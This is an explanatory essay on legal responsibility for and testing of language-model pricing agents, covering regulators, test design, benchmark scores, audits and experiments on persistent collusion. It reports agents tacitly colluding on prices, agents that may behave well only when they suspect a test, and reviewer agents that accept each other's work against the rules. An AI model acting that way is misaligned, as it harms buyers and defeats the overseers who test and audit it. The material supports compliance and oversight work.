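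British guidance is clearer about who answers for an agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". This holds even if another company supplied the agent, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But the guidance covers breaches of consumer law, such as misleading customers. It applies only once the agent has done something illegal, and it doesn't make independent high pricing illegal.

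The CMA has also addressed the situation in the pricing experiments more directly than Glad did. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) reports that the authority warned of "agentic collusion", in which systems that separately optimize prices unintentionally weaken competition. The CMA was warning of a risk, and firms whose systems have this effect may still have broken no rule. Firms that do break the rules can be fined up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026).

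The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors assign responsibility in a similar way. They compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's control, so a firm involved in illegal pricing can't escape liability by blaming its software. As in Britain, this applies only if there is an illegal practice.

### Three ways to end up with P1

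If two competitors each write P1 without contact and their prices rise, this is very probably lawful in both the United States and the EU, because each agent only reacts to public prices. The managers' moral responsibility depends on what they could have known and had the means to check. Neither competitor can excuse a high price by pointing to the other's wording, since each could have changed its own.

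Suppose both firms buy the same template, which contains P1. If each chose it because it was popular and didn't know what the other used, each has a contract with the seller, but there is no agreement between the firms themselves (the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy). The template also contains no confidential data, whereas such data was central to the RealPage case.

The legal risk grows if the seller advertises that prices stay higher when competitors also use the template, and each firm buys it knowing that the other has seen the advertisement. A court could infer that each relied on the other to take part. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar case in 2016, in which a Lithuanian booking platform had sent travel agencies a message about capping their discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded, unless they distanced themselves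 from it or showed otherwise.

American enforcers also pay attention when competitors choose a tool together. In July 2026, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, a landlord that manages over 240,000 apartments and had used RealPage. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) forbids Willow Bridge to agree with competitors, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product. The clause binds only Willow Bridge, but other firms could take it as a warning against recommending a template to each other at a trade fair.

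In the third case, a firm tests P1 and P2, sees average prices of 1.73 and 1.40, and keeps P1. It can no longer claim that the effect was unforeseeable. It might still have a decent reason to reject P2, because 1.40 is below the competitive price and would cost it legitimate profit. In that case it should look for a third text. If it keeps P1 because it likes the extra profit, it is morally in much the same position as a manager who sets the high price personally.

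The firm may legally be in that manager's position too, which protects it. A firm is allowed to decide on its own to keep prices high and hope that its rivals do the same. Glad argued that intent depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, but intent doesn't replace an agreement. If the firm had any contact with the rival, the test results would become dangerous, because they would help show that the firm knew what it was agreeing to. Glad pointed out that queries to a pricing model leave logs and parameter changes leave timestamps.

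This discourages firms from testing, because a firm that tests creates evidence against itself, while one that doesn't can plead ignorance. Avoiding tests in order to stay ignorant is morally no better than knowing. The law partly corrects this incentive. Since November 2024, the Justice Department's guidance for evaluating compliance programs has included questions about whether a company assesses antitrust risks when it introduces AI. A firm that tested its agent and then fixed the prompt would have a good answer to those questions.

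### Harrington's proposal to ban properties of algorithms

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington argued that existing American law does not cover programs that learn to collude without human help, and he proposed a way around the agreement requirement. Courts look for communication because they can't observe the strategy in a manager's head. An authority can examine a program's strategy by reading the code, or by feeding the program invented market histories and recording the prices it sets.

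Harrington therefore proposed to prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties, such as rewarding a rival for high prices and punishing it for low ones. A firm that used such an algorithm would be liable even if it had no agreement with its rivals. To identify these properties, researchers would run learning programs in simulated markets and compare the strategies that led to collusion with those that led to competition. They would also test whether a ban would do much harm to efficient pricing.

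The proposal suits innocuous wording in that nobody has to prove what a manager meant by a sentence. But the experiments show how hard it would be to choose the property. For example, a rule might forbid responding to a rival's price cut more strongly than short-run profit justifies. GPT-4 agents with P1 responded less strongly than that, so they would pass while charging close to the monopoly price. GPT-5.2 would fail because it matched a forced cut in full.

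A rule against strong responses to price cuts could also prohibit ordinary competition. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price responds in full to every cut, and customers often benefit. A regulator could instead look for agents that keep passing up a profitable price cut. This test would flag GPT-4 with P1, but the regulator would have to know how buyers respond to prices, and would penalize incompetent agents along with collusive ones.

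Language models add another difficulty because the property depends on the combination of model, prompt and notes. The same prompt could be legal on one model and illegal on another, and a developer's update could change its status overnight. This is less of an obstacle if a firm whose agent fails a test is first ordered to change the agent, and is fined only if it ignores the order. A merchant who could not have known about the problem would then have a chance to fix it.

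Regulating the text directly would be simpler but probably less effective, because any list of forbidden phrases would miss sentences like those in P1. Jain and Kiran suggest that firms should disclose their prompts and whether their agents can see competitors' information. Public disclosure could backfire, because rivals might copy the wording or treat it as a signal. For that reason, a law firm cited by Fish and colleagues advises clients not to publish anything about their pricing algorithms. Disclosing prompts only to an authority would avoid most of this risk.

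### Deployer, developer and template seller

Responsibility could depend on what each party knows, what it can change and how much it profits. The deployer sees its own prices, can edit the instructions within minutes and keeps the extra profit, so buyers would naturally hold it responsible first. But it usually knows little about the model's tendency to collude, and may not know that its rival uses the same instructions.

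A template seller often does know. It can count how many competing shops have bought the same prompt, and it can test the prompt once for all of them, which costs much less than separate tests. California's law covers people who distribute a common pricing algorithm as well as those who use it, though again only in cases of conspiracy or coercion. A seller who knows that a template raises prices, sells it to both sides of a market and keeps quiet about it arguably bears more responsibility than either customer.

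The developer controls the model's leaning toward collusion and could reduce it for all users at once. However, it doesn't see most of the markets in which its model sets prices, and a general-purpose model has many uses besides pricing. Training a model to charge less than its user wants would also be somewhat disloyal to a paying customer, unless the developer disclosed it. Publishing what developers know about how their models set prices against rivals, and keeping pricing prompts out of training so that information can't pass between competitors through the model, are smaller duties that are easier to justify.

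The Willow Bridge settlement shows how such duties can fit together, with the vendor answering for how the tool works and the landlord for checking it and using it properly. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), if the landlord uses another company's pricing product, it must have the vendor certify that the product meets the rules on competitors' data. Without that certification, the court may appoint a monitor. The landlord must also appoint a compliance officer, audit its operations every year and let the government inspect the code of its own software.

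A certificate for language model agents would have to state how the agents set prices with a particular prompt and model, since P1 agents need no confidential data and a certificate about data alone would not be enough. It would lapse when the developer replaced the model. A deployer who was not told of the change could fairly pass some of the responsibility to the developer, at least until the deployer's own sales records showed that prices had moved.

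## Testing an agent before deployment

A firm can test its agent in a simulated market before letting it set real prices, but a single run can mislead the firm. When Garra ran P1 on DeepSeek-V3.1, 5 of the 21 runs ended at or below the competitive price, so a firm that tested P1 once would have had about a one in four chance of seeing nothing wrong. Under P2, the average price was below the competitive price, but 6 of 21 runs ended above it, so a single run could also have caused a false alarm.

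A reliable result for one prompt is not enough, because managers may later edit the prompt, for example by adding a sentence about protecting margins. The firm needs to show that prices stay near the competitive level across the wordings it might use. It should choose those wordings before the test and decide then how far above the competitive price is acceptable, because if it sets the limit afterwards, it will be tempted to pick one that its agent meets.

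Testing a handful of wordings covers few of the prompts managers might write. Suppose they write 20 versions and all 20 pass. If 14 percent of the possible prompts led to high prices, 20 random ones would still all pass about once in 20 attempts. To rule out a rate above 5 percent with the same confidence, the firm would need about 60 random versions, all passing.

### Running the test

The agent should first be tested without a rival, because low prices from an agent that can't price well don't show that it is competing. In *EconEvals*, a set of economic tests for language models, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) ran each model three times as a single seller, for 300 rounds each time. A run succeeded if prices in the last 100 rounds, excluding the highest and lowest tenth, stayed within 5 percent of the best price. In the market used here, that means roughly 1.71 to 1.89. Gemini 2.5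 Pro failed all three times, so its fairly low prices against a rival are hard to interpret. *EconEvals* also includes a harder single-seller exercise that is closer to what a shop faces over a year, in which buyers' sensitivity to prices keeps shifting and the agent has to anticipate the pattern.

Next, the agent should face copies of itself, as it would if competitors bought the same tool, and then agents built on other models. Testing only against copies can miss collusion, since the DeepSeek agents in Jun Yeong Lee's markets colluded far more alongside Gemini agents than among themselves. A rival that sets random prices, like Garra's third seller, is also useful. If the agent keeps charging much more than its best reply to such a rival, the agent itself is probably the cause of the high prices.

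The firm should then repeat these runs with different wordings and with changes that ought to make no difference, such as a different currency scale. If it divides the runs for each wording evenly among several scales, as Fish and colleagues did, it can use every run to compare both the wordings and the scales.

The firm should also vary the price ceiling in the prompt, and remove it if doing so changes the agent's prices. In EconEvals, an agent that had read a recommendation not to charge more than 38.11 opened at 20.00, which it described in its notes as "roughly in the middle of the range from 0 to 38.11". *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports a small pilot with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and P1 in which new agents opened near the ceiling they saw, above the monopoly price.

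If prices are high, the firm can test whether the agent punishes a rival for cutting its price, using a forced price cut like Tran and Yu's. The firm makes two copies of a running market and has the rival cut its price for one round in only one of them. It should compare the agent's prices in the two copies for about ten rounds after the cut, and run each copy several times because the model's answers are partly random.

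An agent that cares only about its current profit would match roughly 40 percent of the cut. If it matches much more, it may be punishing the rival. If it hardly reacts, fear of punishment has little basis, and the high price may come from habit or too little experimentation. The firm can also compare the rival's total profit in the two copies. If the rival is still better off ten rounds after the cut, the agent's reaction was too weak to deter it. The result helps the firm choose a remedy, since telling the agent to ignore the future is unlikely to lower prices that don't depend on concern about the future.

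Finally, the firm compares average prices and profits over the last 50 rounds with the competitive and monopoly levels. It should leave scores below 0 or above 1 unchanged. EconEvals limits its index to that range, so a pair of agents charging 2.32 gets the same score as a pair charging the monopoly price of 1.925, and agents that sell at a loss get the same score as perfectly competitive ones.

### How many runs are enough

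The number of runs depends on how much results vary between runs with the same wording. Garra's seven runs per wording at the smallest currency scale provide an estimate. The average prices differed by 0.332, with a p-value of 0.0105. With 14 runs in total, this p-value corresponds to a gap about 3.03 times its own uncertainty, so the uncertainty was about 0.11. The spread between runs, measured as a standard deviation, is then

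$$\sigma \approx 0.11\cdot\sqrt{\frac{7}{2}} \approx 0.205$$

Suppose a firm wants to detect an effect half as large, a gap of 0.166. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of finding the gap if it exists. The standard formula gives the number of runs per wording:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2} = \frac{2\cdot 7.84\cdot 0.205^2}{0.166^2} \approx 24$$

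A small correction for estimating the spread brings this to about 25 runs per wording. Halving the detectable gap again, to 0.083, would take nearly 100.

The calculation assumes that runs are independent and that their averages follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with the same spread under both wordings. Its weakest part is the estimate of the spread, which is imprecise because it comes from only 14 runs. The true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.34, so the firm might need between 13 and 66 runs. The firm could reasonably start with about ten runs per wording, measure the spread for its own agent, and recalculate.

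It is better to require that an agent's average price be low enough, even after allowing for chance, than to look for a significant difference between two wordings. A test may find no difference because both wordings lead to high prices or because it has too few runs. Suppose the firm accepts prices up to 1.573, ten cents above the competitive level of 1.473. With 25 runs and a standard deviation of 0.205, the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.07 above the measured average, so the average has to be 1.50 or less. With seven runs, the margin is 0.15 and the average has to be 1.42 or less, which is below the competitive level, so even a perfectly competitive agent would usually fail.

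Testing costs little with a cheap model. Garra paid roughly $100 for the whole project, which included at least 84 runs with two language model agents, or a little over a dollar per run. At that rate, 25 runs for each of 20 wordings would cost about $600, though a stronger model would cost more. Each run takes time because each round depends on the one before, but the firm can carry out many runs at once.

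### Published scores for models

A firm choosing a model could consult existing scores. In EconEvals, Fish and colleagues put two agents in the same two-firm market and calculated the price version of the collusion index. The agents used software tools to look up past prices, keep notes and set their own price. Each model had 21 runs of 300 rounds, except GPT-4.1, which had 12 runs.

| Model | Collusion index | Spread between runs | Successful runs as a single seller |
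|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.27 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.28 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | 0.24 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.39 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0 of 3 |

Each developer's newer models scored lower than its older ones, which fits the view that some high prices are mistakes that better models avoid. GPT-5 priced almost exactly at the competitive level and varied very little from run to run, so a firm testing it could use fewer than 25 runs.

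But GPT-5's low score is weak evidence of how its successor would behave, or how GPT-5 would behave with another prompt. GPT-5.2 reached 0.70 with P1. EconEvals notes that this experiment also used a higher reasoning setting and a different agent design, and any of these differences could explain the gap. A firm that picked GPT-5 for its score and later upgraded, or added a line about profitability to the prompt, could end up with very different prices.

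EconEvals checks the effect of wording, but in a separate test of patience, in which a model chooses between $100 now and a larger sum later. The prompt gave the user one of 36 names. The choice of model accounted for 97.9 percent of the variation in the results, and the names for about 0.3 percent. This suggests that irrelevant details have little effect on the answer to a single question, but it is weak evidence about sentences like those in P1 and P2, which concern the decision itself and can influence hundreds of later rounds.

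The researchers see such scores mainly as a way to rank models and don't expect the exact values to carry over to other settings. A deployer can use the scores to shortlist models, but then still has to test its own prompt.

### What a simulated market leaves out

In a simulation, the researcher can calculate the competitive price because they wrote the demand formula. A firm has to estimate how buyers respond, and a modest error can determine whether an agent looks competitive or fairly collusive. If the differentiation between the two products were 0.30 instead of 0.25, an agent charging 1.55 would be charging the competitive price. If it were 0.20, the competitive price would be 1.39, and the same agent would have a collusion index of 0.31.

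The firm can limit this problem by testing in several simulated markets that cover the plausible range. It can also compare wordings within one market. If one wording consistently leads to prices 20 percent higher than another does, the wording clearly matters, even if nobody knows the exact competitive price.

The firm knows even less about its rivals, since it can't see their prompts or models, and some rivals may be people. Testing the agent against a varied set of simulated rivals is better than testing it only against copies of itself, but a new competitor can still change the market after the test.

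An update to the model makes the test results out of date, and an automatic upgrade would introduce an untested agent under the same name. Deployers should keep using the version they tested for as long as the developer offers it, and repeat the test before switching.

The hardest problem is that an agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, compare this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars recognized official tests and reduced emissions only during them. A language model could behave this way without anyone designing it to. Some of Andon Labs' vending machine agents used the simulation as an excuse for bad behavior. A test would make such agents look worse than they would be in deployment, but it would miss bad behavior in an agent that behaves well only when it suspects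 a test.

A realistic prompt should help, so the firm can use the exact text it plans to deploy, with real product names and its own sales history instead of invented data. It can also let the agent recommend prices for a few weeks while a manager continues to set them. The agent then responds to real market conditions, but the trial doesn't show how rivals would react to the agent's prices. Searching the agent's notes for remarks about a simulation may catch obvious cases, but finding none proves little. Lee and Park found that even a model that wrote openly about cooperating could be wrong about what influenced its prices.

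### Auditing prices after launch

Once the agent is running, an auditor can use its records instead of the simulation. Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that examines the prices an agent has set and what it sold, so the auditor doesn't need access to its code. With a language model agent, the auditor wouldn't have to interpret the prompt either.

The audit is based on regret, the extra profit a seller would have earned with other prices if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. Suppose two firms both charge 1.80 for 100 rounds and each earns 32.7 per round. Either firm could have earned 36.4 per round by charging 1.61 while its rival stayed at 1.80, so each firm's regret is 3.7 per round. If both charge the competitive price of 1.473, neither could have earned more at another price, so their regret is zero.

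The calculation deliberately ignores the possibility that the rival would have answered a price cut with its own. A firm that keeps its price high therefore has high regret whether it does so because it expects retaliation, out of habit or by mistake, and the auditor doesn't have to prove why the agent kept its price high. Hartline and colleagues treat a seller as competitive if its regret shrinks towards zero as it learns.

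Comparing a seller with the best single price can miss collusion if the seller knows something about its customers. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.10 and 0.20. Buyers value each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The second seller always charges 0.66. The first can tell when a buyer values both products at no more than 0.50. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival.

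This earns the first seller about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price for all buyers would have earned about 0.177, so by this measure the seller has nothing to regret. But if it had charged 0.60 every time it charged 0.66, and left the 0.30 unchanged, it would have earned about 0.191. Hartline and colleagues therefore use calibrated regret, which allows a different replacement for each price the seller used:

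$$R = \max_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_t\big(\sigma(p_t)\big)-u_t(p_t)\Big]$$

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *u* is the profit in a round, and *σ* is a rule that replaces each price with another, such as 0.66 with 0.60.

### Finding out what other prices would have earned

To calculate regret exactly, an auditor must know how much the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. Hartline and colleagues solve this by making the seller vary its prices at random and record the probability of each one. Suppose a program charges 1.60 in 5 percent of rounds and sells 40 units each time. The auditor divides 40 by 0.05 and counts 800 units for each of those rounds and zero for every other round. Over many rounds, these counts average to 40, the correct figure. The method also works when demand changes, because the rounds priced at 1.60 are chosen at random.

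This generality requires an enormous amount of data. If an agent has ten possible prices and chooses each with at least a 1 percent chance in every round, the paper's formula requires about 6.8 billion rounds to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, an error of at most 5 percent of the highest price. That figure covers the worst case, and an ordinary market might need far fewer rounds, but an agent that sets one price a day will never produce enough records. Hartline and colleagues consider the method more suitable for online markets with very frequent sales.

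Language model agents also fit the audit poorly because they output a price without stating how likely the alternatives were, and many stop changing their price once they have settled. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, relax the requirements that an agent report these probabilities and try every price. An auditor can estimate the probabilities from the prices an agent charged within a short period, provided its behavior changes slowly. For a price the agent never tried, the auditor assumes the highest sales compatible with the data.

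That assumption makes the test hard to pass for an agent that doesn't experiment. If the agent has only ever charged 1.80, the data can't rule out that all 100 possible buyers would have bought at 1.61, which would have brought in 61 per round, so it fails. An honest agent that has settled at 1.473 could fail in the same way. To pass, it would have to try other prices occasionally, and P2, which encourages experiments, would probably make this easier than P1, which warns about profitability. A firm could also have ordinary software occasionally replace the agent's price with a random one.

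A seller can also pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs. If the unit cost were 1.38 instead of 1.00, the best reply to a rival's price of 1.80 would be 1.80, so two firms colluding at that price would have no regret. In simulations with Q-learning sellers, the refined audit detected high prices when the auditor's estimated range of costs was narrow, but not when it was too wide. Hartline and colleagues suggest that suppliers of pricing software could be required to record the costs their customers enter. A language model agent's prompt usually states the unit cost, so saving each prompt would provide that record.

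The audit works best if every seller in the market takes it. A seller with no calibrated regret can still end up charging high prices if a rival manipulates it, so a deployer that audits only its own agent could get a clean result in a market where buyers pay too much. The rival, however, would have high regret and fail the audit. Two sellers can't both pass with their true costs while keeping prices above competitive levels.

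### Changing agents that are already running

If an audit reveals a problem and the firm replaces P1 with P2, its agent might still keep prices high. The experiments that compared these texts started with new agents, whereas the firm's agent has a long record of high prices and notes explaining why they are a good idea.

Cahyono tested whether established collusion survives a change in incentives, using agents that check each other's work rather than set prices. Two agents each examine a piece of code and report whether it contains a bug. Each then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log, but the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and a message can hold only 200. An agent that follows the rules therefore has to reject everything. An agent earns 10 points for accepting correct work or rejecting incorrect work,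 so accepting usually earns the points.

Agents that never received a reward followed the rules, and no pair of them ever accepted each other's work. Rewarded pairs began accepting each other's work after a few episodes, which Cahyono counts as collusion. Cahyono saved each pair's history after the second time this happened, then continued the pairs from those histories under various conditions, with 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted.

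| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for breaking the rule | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

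Removing the reward alone did not end the collusion. Replacing one agent while rewards were off ended it for the pair, because the newcomer always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts. With rewards on, collusion usually returned, even when the newcomer used a different model. Deleting part of the memory failed in eight of nine cases. Removing the cause worked at once. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, they read them and rejected nearly all the faulty work.

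"Collusion" is a strong word for accepting a summary when the rules demand something impossible, and Cahyono calls the initial behavior a reasonable adaptation. The result also varied with the task. When GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that rewards had stopped nearly ended the collusion, though only five histories were available.

Evidence from markets is even thinner. In the pilot with P1, Cahyono ran five two-firm markets for 30 rounds. Prices in three settled in a range from halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices to 20 percent above the monopoly price, and prices in the other two stayed above the monopoly price. Replacing an agent in the three markets disrupted the pattern, but only because the new agent opened near the price ceiling, which would have left buyers worse off. In a second pilot, five sellers traded in an auction while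 a simulated chief executive pressured them over their margins. When Cahyono withdrew that pressure mid-run, with or without an announcement, prices did not change. Sellers who had also lost their memory read the public record of trades and kept asking the same price. This is a weak test, because most of these prices were already close to the competitive level and no seller could gain by charging less, but it shows how a price can persist after the instructions and notes behind it are gone.

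A pricing agent's prompt contains a similar record, with up to 100 rounds of past prices, so deleting the notes would still leave information that might keep prices high. Cahyono did not test a switch from P1 to another text in a market where undercutting is profitable. A firm could test one by copying its live agent's notes and price record into a simulation, inserting the new text, and running it with and without the notes. If prices stay high in both versions, the firm could also shorten the price record or start over with a new agent, after checking where that agent sets its first price.
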